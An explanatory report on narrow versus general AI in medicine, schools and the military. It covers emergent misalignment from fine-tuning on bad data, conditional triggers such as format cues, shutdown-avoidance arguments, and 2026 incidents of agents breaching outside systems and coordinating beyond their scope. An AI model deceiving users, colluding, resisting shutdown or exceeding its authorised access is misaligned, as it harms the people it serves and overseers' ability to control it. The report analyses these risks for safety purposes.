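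Copies trained on wrong advice in any of the fields gave broadly malicious answers, while copies trained on correct advice did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obvious nonsense, and it is harder to spot by eye in training data. Ten of the 44 questions concerned health, so the copy trained on wrong educational advice comes close to testing whether bad teaching material can affect medical answers. However, the main results combine all 44 questions.

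A small amount of bad data may be enough to make a model misaligned. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) reused OpenAI's examples of wrong advice on education, careers and car maintenance to train smaller open models. After training on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, one of these models, OLMo 3, gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Training on 5% of them, about 300 examples, produced roughly the same rate.

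When the researchers removed the 20% of training examples they had calculated to be most influential, the rate fell to about 40%. Removing the 20% that an automatic safety filter rated most harmful barely changed the rate. A hospital that deletes only the most shocking errors from its training data may therefore leave in the ones that cause the harm.

### Which models are affected

Training on insecure code makes models misaligned less reliably than the early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing copies trained on secure and insecure code. They asked each model to complete 240 neutral sentences, including one about what it would do if a trusted person betrayed it. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters (the numerical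 weights that training adjusts).

Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 open models do worse on the same test, partly because a model trained to endanger patients will do badly on questions about human safety. Only 7 of the 12 also became less truthful on a separate test of general knowledge, which is better evidence that the damage extended beyond medical advice.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, dealt with this overlap by removing test questions on the subject of the training data. They fine-tuned 8 open models on 13 sets of bad examples and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each behaviour, they calculated how far the model had moved towards the worst possible result:

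shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model gave deceptive answers 20% of the time before training and 60% after, the shift is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5, because the rate rose by 0.4 out of a possible 0.8. Averaged over all behaviours and training sets, the shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed. Ministral also became less competent, which may account for part of its score. Qwen3.8's low score may be due to the fine-tuning method, which changed only some parts of the model's unusual design.

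Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with model size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they could not check what happens above 200 billion. The two newest models shifted least, which is encouraging, but each result comes from a single training run.

They also found that the eight standard questions can miss real changes. Averaged across the models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no malicious answers to those questions but did increase discrimination. A school that checked a fine-tuned model only for violent or bizarre answers could overlook a change that affected its pupils' marks.

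Misaligned models at first seemed to recover after seeing only a few good examples, but *An Emergent Mirage*, a sceptical study from July 2026, traced most of this recovery to differences in the length of the training answers. Training a model on bad advice can clearly change its behaviour in other areas, but the rate measured on one model and dataset is a poor guide to the rate on another.

### Causes and remedies

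The best-known explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that bad examples strengthen a malicious one. Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret. One pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Directly strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

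These interventions show that the pattern influences the behaviour, but they don't explain why training strengthens the pattern. Other researchers suggest that the cause is the intent the examples imply, or features of the training process. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules and found none that taught the narrow task equally well with clearly less harm elsewhere.

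Schreiber and Goldstein had more success by stopping training early. In models that became misaligned from training on insecure code, an average of 93% of the coding skill appeared before the broader harm did. A developer could save copies during training and keep the last safe one. This failed with reckless medical advice, because the harm appeared long before the model had learned the task.

Training on good examples can also help. Wang and colleagues used about 200 of them to reverse the effect of training on insecure code, and *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) studies mixing general safety examples into a customer's training data. A supplier that lets customers fine-tune its models could add such examples to every customer's data.

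But good results after such treatment may be misleading. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no malicious answers when asked how to relieve boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were malicious when the question mentioned a fishing trip.

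The same thing happened with code. When 90% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. An instruction to format the answer like computer code raised the figure to 25%. Training on 10,000 good examples afterwards did not fully remove this effect. Dubiński and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4.1 after training on the "educational" examples, which had looked safe in the original study.

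A test therefore has to resemble the setting in which people will use the model. If the model gives malicious answers only when text is laid out like a clinical record, testers may ask thousands of ordinary chat questions without seeing one.

### One model for medicine, teaching and war

Researchers appear not to have published any experiment in which they adapted one model to medicine, teaching and war, then checked whether adapting it to each use damaged its behaviour in the others. They have separately tested fine-tuning on bad medical advice and on bad educational advice, but seem not to have tested military fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein imagine a defence ministry that trains a model to refuse less often and accidentally gets one that deceives its users.

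Existing results give limited support to the fear that teaching a model to discuss weapons accurately would corrupt its medical advice. Betley's group trained some models to comply with harmful requests, and these gave malicious answers much less often than the models it trained on insecure code. Wang and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4o without safety training and found harmful answers in a few areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but no general pattern of malicious ones. Those answers are reason enough to keep such a model out of schools, but they don't show that accurate teaching about weapons would make medical advice worse.

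A hospital that fine-tunes a model on well-checked records also has little reason to expect emergent misalignment, because fine-tuning on correct advice did not cause it. The danger comes from bad records that nobody notices or that an attacker adds. Even then, the damage stays in the fine-tuned copy unless it enters the shared model.

Breadth adds risk because training a general model for one task can damage its behaviour on others. A fracture detector trained on wrong labels will miss fractures, but a general model trained on similar errors could also give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects, such as telling a bored teenager to take expired medicine. If several departments share one copy of a general model, the hospital has to retest it for all of them after a change, including those that did not ask for the change.

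### Why a narrow system may be easier to stop

A system can go wrong without resisting correction. Whether people could still stop it is the subject of Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that a dangerous agent needs three properties, each of which comes in degrees:

- intelligence, meaning knowledge and the ability to reason with it
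- affordances, the range of actions it can take in the world
- goal-directedness, a tendency to prefer some outcomes and act to bring them about

The argument about losing control starts with an agent that pursues a goal over a long period. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a capable agent may treat shutdown as an obstacle. To prevent shutdown, the agent must understand that people intend to switch it off, and then deceive them, persuade someone to help, or break into another computer. A narrow system may lack the knowledge to do any of this. A program that steers a car, for example, does not need to know what a data centre is or how to write a convincing email.

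Bengio and colleagues claim that removing any one of the three properties would prevent most forms of this danger. Developers can limit intelligence by training a system on a small dataset for one task, or by using a general model to train a smaller specialised one. They can also restrict the system's actions to that task.

A preference alone does little harm. By Bengio and colleagues' definition, even a classifier has a preference if its developer gives one answer extra weight, as when a hospital trains a fracture detector to treat a missed fracture as twenty times worse than a false alarm. There is no reason to fear that this detector will resist replacement, because it can only label X-rays and has no knowledge of anything else.

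The paper claims only that narrow agents "might be operated safely" if their limited abilities keep the risk small enough. It warns that narrowness cannot entirely remove the risks of agency, and that several narrow systems could collude. For example, a system that finds software flaws and another that writes persuasive messages might together do what neither could alone. A small model derived from a general one may also keep more knowledge than its task requires, though some methods try to remove the excess.

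The argument makes sense for systems that would have to outwit people, but its premises about future agents remain uncertain. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how likely a permanent loss of control is, and call for precaution because it could be so severe. They also show how easily people could undo a restriction that limits a system to answering questions. If a program repeatedly asks the system what to do next and carries out each answer, the two form an agent. A hospital could create one by accident by connecting an advisory model directly to its ordering software.

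Breadth also makes a system harder to stop because more work depends on it. If a hospital uses one agent for appointments, letters, records and drug orders, switching it off because of dosing errors interrupts all four. Managers may delay the shutdown while they look for a replacement, which can happen even if the agent does not resist. Separate permissions for each job would let the hospital suspend only drug ordering.

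### Services, tools and agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed dividing the work among many specialised services. Each would do a bounded task with limited time and resources, and some would help develop new services. Society could then get very broad abilities without building one agent that pursued its own long-term plans. In a hospital, one service might read scans, another check doses and a third arrange appointments.

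The advantage of Drexler's design is that people can inspect what passes from one service to the next and replace a faulty part. But if software passes every result along automatically, the collection can act much like a single general agent. Bengio and colleagues' warning about collusion also applies to these services. The design is safer only if someone limits what the services can do together.

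The physicist Anthony Aguirre draws the boundary differently in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), arguing that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would put the heaviest restrictions on systems that have all three. AlphaFold would avoid them because, although extremely capable, it does not act by itself. This test is useful for assessing loss of control, but it gives less attention to what a system is connected to. A system with little generality can still be dangerous if it controls weapons, as the Patriot battery that shot down a British jet did.

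Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, gave the main reason to doubt that people will keep using AI only as a tool. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), he argued that users will prefer agents because a tool must wait for a person to read its advice and act on it. Agents can also become more capable by choosing what information to collect and which calculations to run. He therefore expected companies that insist on tools to lose to competitors that use agents.

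Developments since then fit Gwern's prediction, as the leading companies are building agents and Pentagon staff make their own on GenAI.mil. But his argument is about incentives, which institutions can change. Radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial still made the decisions, and they had fewer readings to do. Preferring agents also doesn't require preferring general ones, since a self-driving car acts by itself within a narrow task.

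### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 showed that general agents can go beyond their assigned tasks. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had coordinated the attack. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

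This is evidence that agents with wide abilities and network access can act outside their authorised scope, and that copies meant to work separately can cooperate. It makes the worry about collusion less speculative, although these were not narrow systems. The risk also depends heavily on access, since an agent without a route to the outside network could not have reached those organisations.

None of these agents was treating patients, marking essays or choosing targets, so the incidents do not show how often a general system would fail at such work. Nor were the incidents a permanent loss of control, because people were able to intervene. But OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until about a week after it ended. A hospital that took a week to notice unauthorised drug orders would have injured people by then, even if it could then stop the agent at once.

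### Narrow systems that could cause a catastrophe

A narrow system can cause a catastrophe without escaping anyone's control. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert who wants to make a biological weapon needs only a model with powerful biological abilities. Large cyberattacks do not require general intelligence either. AI progress is uneven, so the first society-wide disaster might come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in everything else.

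The article is an opinion piece, but an experiment on chemical weapons supports its reasoning. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues took a program that designs possible medicines and normally penalises toxicity, and made it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and turning a design into a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules. Still, the program's expertise was unsafe even though it could not do unrelated tasks such as writing an essay or planning a journey.

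Software can spread beyond its maker's control without being intelligent. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself between computers. It reached an estimated 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, and he could not stop it. Administrators stopped it within days, partly because it couldn't change its methods in response to theirs. A system with broader knowledge might have found another way in.

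These examples show that being narrow does not make an AI system safe, but breadth could still add to the risk of losing control. Transformer accepts that some risks, including loss of control, depend on AGI. Breadth can also make deliberate misuse easier. A molecule-design program is most useful to a chemist, whereas a general model might help someone with less training understand the results and plan the next step.

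### The contributions of breadth, autonomy, access and expertise

Breadth gives a system more behaviours that training can damage and more ways to get around an obstacle. Autonomy reduces the time people have to notice a mistake. Access determines what the system can affect, and dangerous expertise determines how much harm people could do by misusing its knowledge. The table applies these distinctions to five systems.

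| System | Breadth | Autonomy | Access | Dangerous expertise | Main route to serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework chatbot | High | Low | Low | Depends on the model | Harmful advice to many pupils |
| Sepsis alert | Low | Low | Patient records | Low | Staff trust it and miss an illness |
| Molecule-design program | Low | Low | Low | High | Someone misuses its designs |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Low | High | Missiles | Low | It fires before the crew can correct an error |
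| General agent that orders drugs | High | High | Records and prescriptions | Depends on the model | Wrong orders, possibly by a route nobody expected |

For the last system, suppose the hospital replaces the general model with a narrow dosing program but leaves its permission to order drugs. This removes most of the danger that the system will deceive staff or find an unexpected way around a restriction, but the new program could still order tenfold overdoses for every patient on a ward. If the hospital instead keeps the general model but removes its permission to order, a clinician has a chance to catch the same mistake before any drugs are ordered.

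In treatment, marking and targeting, the more immediate danger is an ordinary mistake that takes effect at once, so limiting what a system can do by itself should usually come before limiting what it knows. A laboratory that holds a program for designing toxins should first limit who can use it. Limiting breadth becomes more important as agents get better at planning and breaking into computers, because a capable agent may regain permissions that people have revoked.

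## Restricting a system to one task

An institution that wants to use a general-purpose model for one job can give it instructions, limit what it is allowed to read and do, accept only certain answers, or use ordinary software for the step with serious consequences. A developer can also keep some knowledge out of the model, train a smaller one, or build a narrow system. Methods that change more of the system usually cost more, but some inexpensive ones are effective. For example, a hospital that denies a model permission to prescribe does more to prevent an overdose than a developer who removes virology from its training data.

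### Instructions and topic filters

The simplest restriction is a standing instruction, such as "Discuss only the patient's insulin plan". A supplier can also train the model to refuse off-topic requests, and can add a filter, which is a second program that blocks requests or answers on other subjects. These measures make off-task answers rarer but can't rule them out, because the model keeps all its abilities. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason people who try to get round such measures sometimes succeed.

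Even when nobody tries to get around a filter, a small failure rate adds up. If the filter misses one off-topic request in 1,000 and pupils send 10,000 such requests a month, about ten get through. The filter also doesn't prevent bad answers on the permitted subject, such as an insulin assistant advising someone to take ten times the right dose.

### Limits on data, tools and permissions

In computer security, the principle of least privilege is that each part of a system gets only the permissions its task requires. For a language model used in a hospital, this means that the hospital's own software controls the model's account. The account might be able to read today's glucose readings but not psychiatric notes, and save a draft letter but not order a drug. If the model produces an order anyway, the prescribing software rejects it.

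This guarantee depends on whether the access software works and whether someone has set it up correctly, not on the model's behaviour. Administrators tend to widen permissions when narrow ones get in the way, and may forget to narrow them again. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated, so an institution should attempt the forbidden actions itself before relying on the limits. Permissions also can't stop a model from doing its permitted task badly, so a model that may only draft letters can still put the wrong diagnosis in one.

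### Fixed outputs, with an option to abstain

Ordinary software can also check the model's answer against a list, such as "fracture", "no fracture" and "refer to a doctor", and treat anything else as a referral. Every result is then on the list, which makes errors countable, but it can still be wrong. Without the option to refer, the model has to guess when someone uploads an ankle X-ray to a program for wrists. Too rigid a format can also cause errors, as it apparently did when researchers made health chatbots choose one of four letters.

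Abstaining helps only if the model is more likely to abstain on cases it would get wrong. Suppose it gets 100 of 1,000 X-rays wrong, and the hospital has it refer the 150 it is least confident about to doctors. If those 150 include 60 of the errors, the model makes 40 errors on the other 850 X-rays, a rate of 4.7%. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the referrals include only about 15 of the errors. The error rate on the rest stays at about 10%, even though doctors have 150 more X-rays to read. Testers therefore have to count the errors the model would have made on the referred cases as well as its errors on the rest.

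### A conventional rule for the step that matters

A language model can gather or sort information and leave the decision to an ordinary program that follows written rules. The same information then always produces the same decision, and staff can read the rules and test each branch. This is one of the strongest restrictions available to a buyer, but it requires experts who can write the rules. Doctors can do so for many insulin adjustments, but nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether an essay is original. The program also doesn't check the information it receives from the model, so an error there leads to a wrong decision even if the program applies the rules correctly.

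### Filtering the training text

A developer who doesn't want a model to know something can leave it out of the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

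A program first searched every document for listed terms and let most through. The stricter version removed every document the search flagged, about 8% of the main training text. In another version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged in the final phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology. The researchers saw no loss of performance in unrelated subjects. They had to prepare the biology questions carefully, because always picking the longest answer in the original multiple-choice test would have scored 46%.

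The knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times more than models protected by methods applied after training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which a customer might do without meaning to restore the knowledge, did not bring it back, although it quickly undid one of the post-training methods. O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms.

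A more basic limit of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned if someone supplies that information in a document. No combination of defences in the study withstood every attack. But a supplier could also make use of a model's ability to draw on outside information, for instance by connecting it to a restricted database only when a trusted user is working with it. A hospital could have a model take drug information from a list that its pharmacists maintain, though the model might still misread the list.

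Filtering seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with studies that had removed toxic text, and concluded that filtering appears insufficient to stop a model from producing such text. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while rudeness needs no precise knowledge. If so, an exam board has little reason to expect filtering to stop a model from marking down non-native phrasing.

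### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering training data depends on accurate labels, which are expensive to produce for hundreds of millions of documents. It also requires a separate training run for each version of a model. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed confining the unwanted knowledge to one part of the model and deleting that part afterwards.

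During training, a calculation called the gradient determines the size and direction of each adjustment to a model's numerical weights. Normally every example can adjust every weight. In gradient routing, the developer labels certain examples, such as virology papers, and blocks or reduces the adjustments they make to weights outside a chosen group. After training, the developer deletes that group.

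The method can work even when some labels are missing. Once the chosen weights have become useful for predicting virology text, training on unlabelled virology papers tends to adjust them too, an effect the researchers call absorption. In a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, they tried to remove what the model had learned from stories about trees and forests. When they labelled only some of those stories, routing removed more than filtering did, but it made the model worse at other stories.

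Their larger test, on a 0.7-billion-parameter model, used just 20 words related to virology as labels. Deleting the chosen weights initially damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text more than those of text about dangerous biology. The researchers repaired the model with brief further training, then retrained it on two of the biology documents to see whether the knowledge came back. Prediction error was still 0.182 above its original level on the biology text, compared with 0.032 on ordinary text. This suggests the method had removed some knowledge specific to the biology text, although the remaining difference was modest.

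In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the technique and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. At the same level of general performance, their model knew less biology than models trained on filtered text. It took 350 steps of retraining to recover the lost knowledge, compared with 50 for a model whose biology knowledge was removed after training by a standard method. A model trained on strictly filtered text also took 350 steps, but the filter had removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment along with biology. The new method needed 5–6% more computation to reach a given level of general knowledge.

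The researchers also measured how much unwanted knowledge remains in a model when labels are missing. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, the finished model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

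Roland and colleagues, mainly at the company AE Studio, trained an 800-million-parameter model with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A supplier could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for a school. The four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run, whereas filtering the training data would need a separate run for each combination.

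The researchers scored each model by how much ordinary training would give equally good predictions. A score of 0.60 on a removed subject means that the model predicts text on that subject as well as a normal model does 60% of the way through its training. When they labelled only half the data, the modular model scored 0.60 on removed subjects and the filtered models scored 0.85, so the modular model retained less about those subjects. Its score was still well above zero, probably because training on ordinary English also helps a model predict much of a virology paper.

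Removal became more effective as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the researchers ran only one test at each of the two largest sizes. They did not test the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, which might weaken the separation. They also warn that it may be impossible to separate subjects that overlap heavily. For example, removing virology could damage a model's advice about vaccines.

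All these experiments removed a few subjects from a model and left it otherwise general. An institution that wants a model for one task needs it to keep one ability and lose the others, which none of the experiments attempted. Removing knowledge is therefore mainly useful to suppliers worried about misuse, and it would not stop a hospital's model from suggesting the wrong dose of a common drug.

### Small specialised models and purpose-built systems

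Fine-tuning a large model for one task does not remove its other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research by Jain and others, which found that fine-tuning usually leaves those abilities in place under a thin layer of changes, and that further training can quickly restore them. To get a model without them, a developer can train a small one from scratch on examples of the task. If there are too few examples, the developer can use a larger model to label more, but the small model will then learn some of the larger one's mistakes.

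A purpose-built system also restricts its inputs. Software that reads mammograms accepts an image and returns a score, so nobody can ask it for medical advice. Relins and Birks also see the difficulty of building such systems as an advantage, because it limits their number enough for regulators and auditors to keep up. But they acknowledge that narrow AI has a bad record in criminal justice.

The table gives the main cost of each method and the signs that it has failed.

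| Method | Main cost | How staff could notice a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and topic filters | Blocks some legitimate requests | Off-topic answers in a sample of conversations |
| Limits on data, tools and permissions | Someone must set and review each permission | Rejected attempts, or actions nobody authorised, in the access log |
| Fixed outputs and abstention | People must handle the referred cases | A sudden change in the referral rate, or errors in a checked sample |
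| Conventional rule | Experts must write and update it | Entries that differ from the original recording or document |
| Filtering or removing knowledge | A new training run and possible damage to related subjects | Correct answers on removed subjects, or new errors on neighbouring ones |
| Small specialised model | Labelled examples and retraining | Falling accuracy when the cases change |
| Purpose-built narrow system | Data, specialists and development time | Errors that appear when staff compare results with later outcomes |

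Several of these signs appear only if someone looks for them. For example, if a topic filter blocks a frightened patient's question, the patient may close the app without complaining.

### One insulin dose in UpDoc

UpDoc is a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in December 2025 as substantially equivalent to an existing insulin tool. Six months later the company announced it as the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models".

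FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a Conversation Service and a separate Clinical Service, and says the software computes insulin instructions from a plan set by a healthcare provider. It does not mention a language model. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, an analysis by the medical-software consultancy Innolitics, finds a similar division in the company's patent, where a language model collects defined pieces of information and a clinical algorithm contains the dosing rule. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient Facing LLM*, by the law firm Steptoe, also describes the dosing as a locked algorithm.

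On this understanding of the design, a dose passes through the following steps. The numbers are invented and are not medical advice.

1. In a web portal, the doctor chooses the type of insulin, the current dose (20 units), the maximum dose (40 units) and the target for morning blood glucose (80 to 130 milligrams per decilitre). The doctor also chooses a rule: if the average of the last three mornings is above the target, add 2 units, but if any reading is below 70, subtract 4 units.
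2. The patient, whose last two readings were 128 and 126, reports today's reading of 158. She can type it, say it, or let a glucose meter send it by Bluetooth.
3. If she says it, the Conversation Service turns her words into an entry containing the number, the date and the type of reading.
4. The Clinical Service calculates the average, 137, and adds 2 units. It checks that the result, 22, is below the maximum.
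5. The app tells her to take 22 units.

The language model never chooses the dose, so it can't repeat a wrong dose from its training text, and the patient can't persuade it to give a larger one. A pharmacist can check the rule before anyone uses it, and no faulty entry can raise the dose above 40 units. These protections assume that the patient sees the exact number calculated. If the language model rewords the instruction, the software has to check that it still says "22 units".

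If the patient actually said "fifty-eight", the right dose is 16 units because 58 is below 70. But if the Conversation Service records 158, the app tells her to take 22 units, 6 more than the plan allows, just after her blood sugar fell too low. The 40-unit maximum wouldn't catch the error because 22 is an ordinary dose. A rule that flags unusual readings wouldn't catch it either, because 158 is closer to her recent readings than 58 is. Showing the number on the screen and asking her to confirm it probably would. A Bluetooth meter would remove the need to interpret speech.

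Other errors can get past the dosing rule. The patient may report a reading taken after breakfast as a morning reading. She may mention that she feels shaky, and the model may not record it as a symptom. The doctor may set the wrong target. If the patient asks whether to double up after a missed dose, the model may answer from its general knowledge.

The public record doesn't show how often such errors happen. The FDA summary marks both clinical studies and non-clinical performance as "Not applicable". The FDA accepted UpDoc's usability studies as evidence that patients and clinicians could operate the app safely, but the summary gives no error rate for turning speech into entries. Innolitics traces the product to a Stanford trial of voice-based insulin management, but that trial was published in 2023, two years before the clearance, so it can't show how accurately the cleared version records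 speech.

The FDA also agreed in advance to certain future changes, including new languages, new ways of entering data and a different maximum dose. UpDoc must keep the dosing deterministic, so the same entries always give the same dose. Readings imported from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. These are good requirements for the calculation, but adding Mandarin could change how often the model misunderstands a patient even if the dosing rule stays the same. UpDoc should therefore measure conversation errors again in each language.

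AI models can make frequent errors when they turn difficult recordings into structured entries. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) tested general models that convert police body-camera video into records. Even models that ranked well attributed 27.7% to 47.6% of utterances to the wrong speaker, and 13.6% to 29.5% of the events they reported had no support in the footage. These rates do not apply to UpDoc, because recording one number from one patient is a much easier task. The study also lists what a person needs to contest an entry, including the footage, the model version and the error rates. An insulin app could similarly keep the recording with the number it extracted, if the patient agrees.

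### Whether a wrapper can make a system narrow

Relins and Birks argue that regulators should "follow the model, not the wrapper". In their view, safety testing should treat a system as general if a general-purpose model performs any step in it, even one as small as extracting fields from text, because the weaknesses of that step carry through to the final output. The Conversation Service performs such a step, so UpDoc is a good test of the claim.

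An early error, such as a misheard meter reading, can reach the final decision, but the whole system is still easier to test than an open-ended chatbot. A tester can record 3,000 spoken readings from representative patients and compare the system's entries with the patients' meters. If all 3,000 entries are right, the error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The tester can also compare accents and age groups, which is necessary because speech-recognition error rates differ between groups of speakers. When a dose is wrong, an investigator can check the recording, the entry and the calculation separately to find out whether the supplier or the doctor's plan was at fault.

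Their rule would also classify Zhong and colleagues' X-ray system as general. That system is built on a general model but restricted to returning a disease score. Treating it like a chatbot would add work without finding more errors.

Relins and Birks have the better argument, however, about UpDoc's conversation with the patient. The patient can ask anything, and a reassuring answer while her blood sugar is dangerously low could hurt her even if the dose doesn't change. It makes sense to test the dosing as a narrow function and the conversation as a general system.

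To judge other wrappers, a buyer should ask what can pass from the general model to the consequential step, and what else the model can tell the user. If only a number within a fixed range can pass, testers can measure that step as they would a narrow tool. If a free-text summary goes to someone who acts on it, the wrapper changes little. Relins and Birks's rule is a good default until the supplier shows which case applies, because the supplier knows how the parts connect and the buyer usually does not.

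A buyer should also ask whether the product needs a language model. Innolitics lists an older tool, iSage Rx, that supports insulin adjustment for adults with type 2 diabetes and connects to glucose meters by Bluetooth. For a patient who has such a meter and is comfortable using a screen, a language model adds a possible source of error and perhaps little benefit. The risk may be worth taking for someone who can't read small print or finds forms difficult. A trial could measure whether such patients control their blood sugar better with one.

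### Illustrations for an exam and for intelligence reports

Schools and armed forces could use the same division of work. The two designs below are illustrations, not existing products.

In a biology exam with 60 one-mark points, a general model could look for the passage in a student's script that earns each point. For each one, it would return the passage, "none" or "refer to a marker". Software would reject any passage that did not appear word for word in the script and add up the marks according to the exam board's scheme. The model couldn't invent evidence or award a mark for elegant style alone, and a student who appealed could see which passage had earned each mark.

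The model could still miss a correct point if the wording is unusual. Suppose it misses 2% of the points earned by native speakers and 5% of those earned by other students. Among students who deserve all 60 marks, native speakers would lose an average of 1.2 marks and the others 3. The exam board would have to measure that gap and have people check the points marked "none". The design would not suit essays that examiners judge as a whole.

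A model that sorts intelligence reports could give each report a region, a subject and an urgency level from fixed lists, or mark it "unsure". Under a written rule, reports marked urgent or "unsure" would go to an analyst immediately, and the rest would go into a searchable queue. The model would have no permission to delete a report, contact a unit or add anything to a target list.

The most dangerous error for a system that labels military messages by urgency would be to leave a warning in the queue. If 10,000 messages arrive in a day and the rule sends 500 to analysts, 9,500 remain in the queue. Suppose analysts read a random 300 of those and find nothing urgent. The true share of urgent messages could still be as high as 1%, or 95 messages that day. If they repeat this for ten days and find nothing urgent in 3,000 messages, the upper limit falls to about 10 a day. The force would have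 to decide whether it could accept that number. It would also need a new assessment before anyone used the urgency labels to choose targets.

### Problems that narrowing cannot fix

A narrow system pursues a bad objective just as reliably as a good one. If a doctor sets a patient's glucose target too low, UpDoc is designed to keep raising the dose until the patient reaches that target, unless a low reading or the maximum dose stops it first. The system used to calculate A-level grades in 2020 had a similar fault.

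Biased data can also make a harmful system look accurate. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) analysed 76 worksheets in which participants discussed 13 police uses of AI. Tools that predict reoffending use arrests or convictions as a proxy for crimes committed. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, the tool will rate that group as more dangerous. A tester who compares its predictions with later arrests will find it accurate, because the same bias affects those arrests. Using fewer inputs or a smaller model would not help. To detect the bias, the tester would need evidence of offending that did not come from the police. One participant also asked whether such a tool would prevent reoffending at all.

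Restricting a system to one task does not make its use lawful. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The software only compared faces in public places with a list. The court objected, among other things, that the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras, a problem that a more accurate program would not have fixed.

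## Human review and official approval

After an institution has tested and restricted a system, it usually relies on two more safeguards. Staff review the output before anyone acts on it, and a public authority approves the product or sets rules for its use. Review fails if the reviewer cannot recognise a wrong answer in the time available. Approval works only if people use the product for the purpose the authority examined, which is hard to ensure when the product can respond to almost any request.

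### When checking takes as long as doing the work

Relins and Birks argue that human review suits narrow tools but fails in many uses of general-purpose models. A narrow tool and its reviewer do different jobs. For example, a face-recognition program reports a match, and an officer, without having to repeat the comparison, adds information the program lacks, such as that the suspect was in prison on the day of the crime.

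When a general model summarises a case file, it does the officer's own job. To find a mistake in the summary, the officer must already know the right analysis or work it out from the file. An officer who can do either doesn't need the summary. Relins and Birks therefore call it incoherent to promise both that automating analysis will save time and that human judgement will make the same analysis safe.

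Suppose an officer takes 45 minutes to read a file and 15 to summarise it. If a model writes the summary and she checks it against the whole file, she saves at most 15 minutes. If she spends 5 minutes reading only the summary, she saves 55 minutes but can't notice what the model left out. Saving 15 minutes is still worthwhile, but a manager who has promised to save 55 minutes per file is relying on officers not to check the summaries against the full files.

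The dilemma mostly disappears when an output is much easier to check than to produce. Drawing up a month's rota for 40 nurses is hard, but ordinary software can immediately confirm that nobody works two shifts on the same day. If a model finds three messages about a bridge among 10,000, an analyst can read those three in a minute. This would reveal any message the model had wrongly selected, but not any it had missed.

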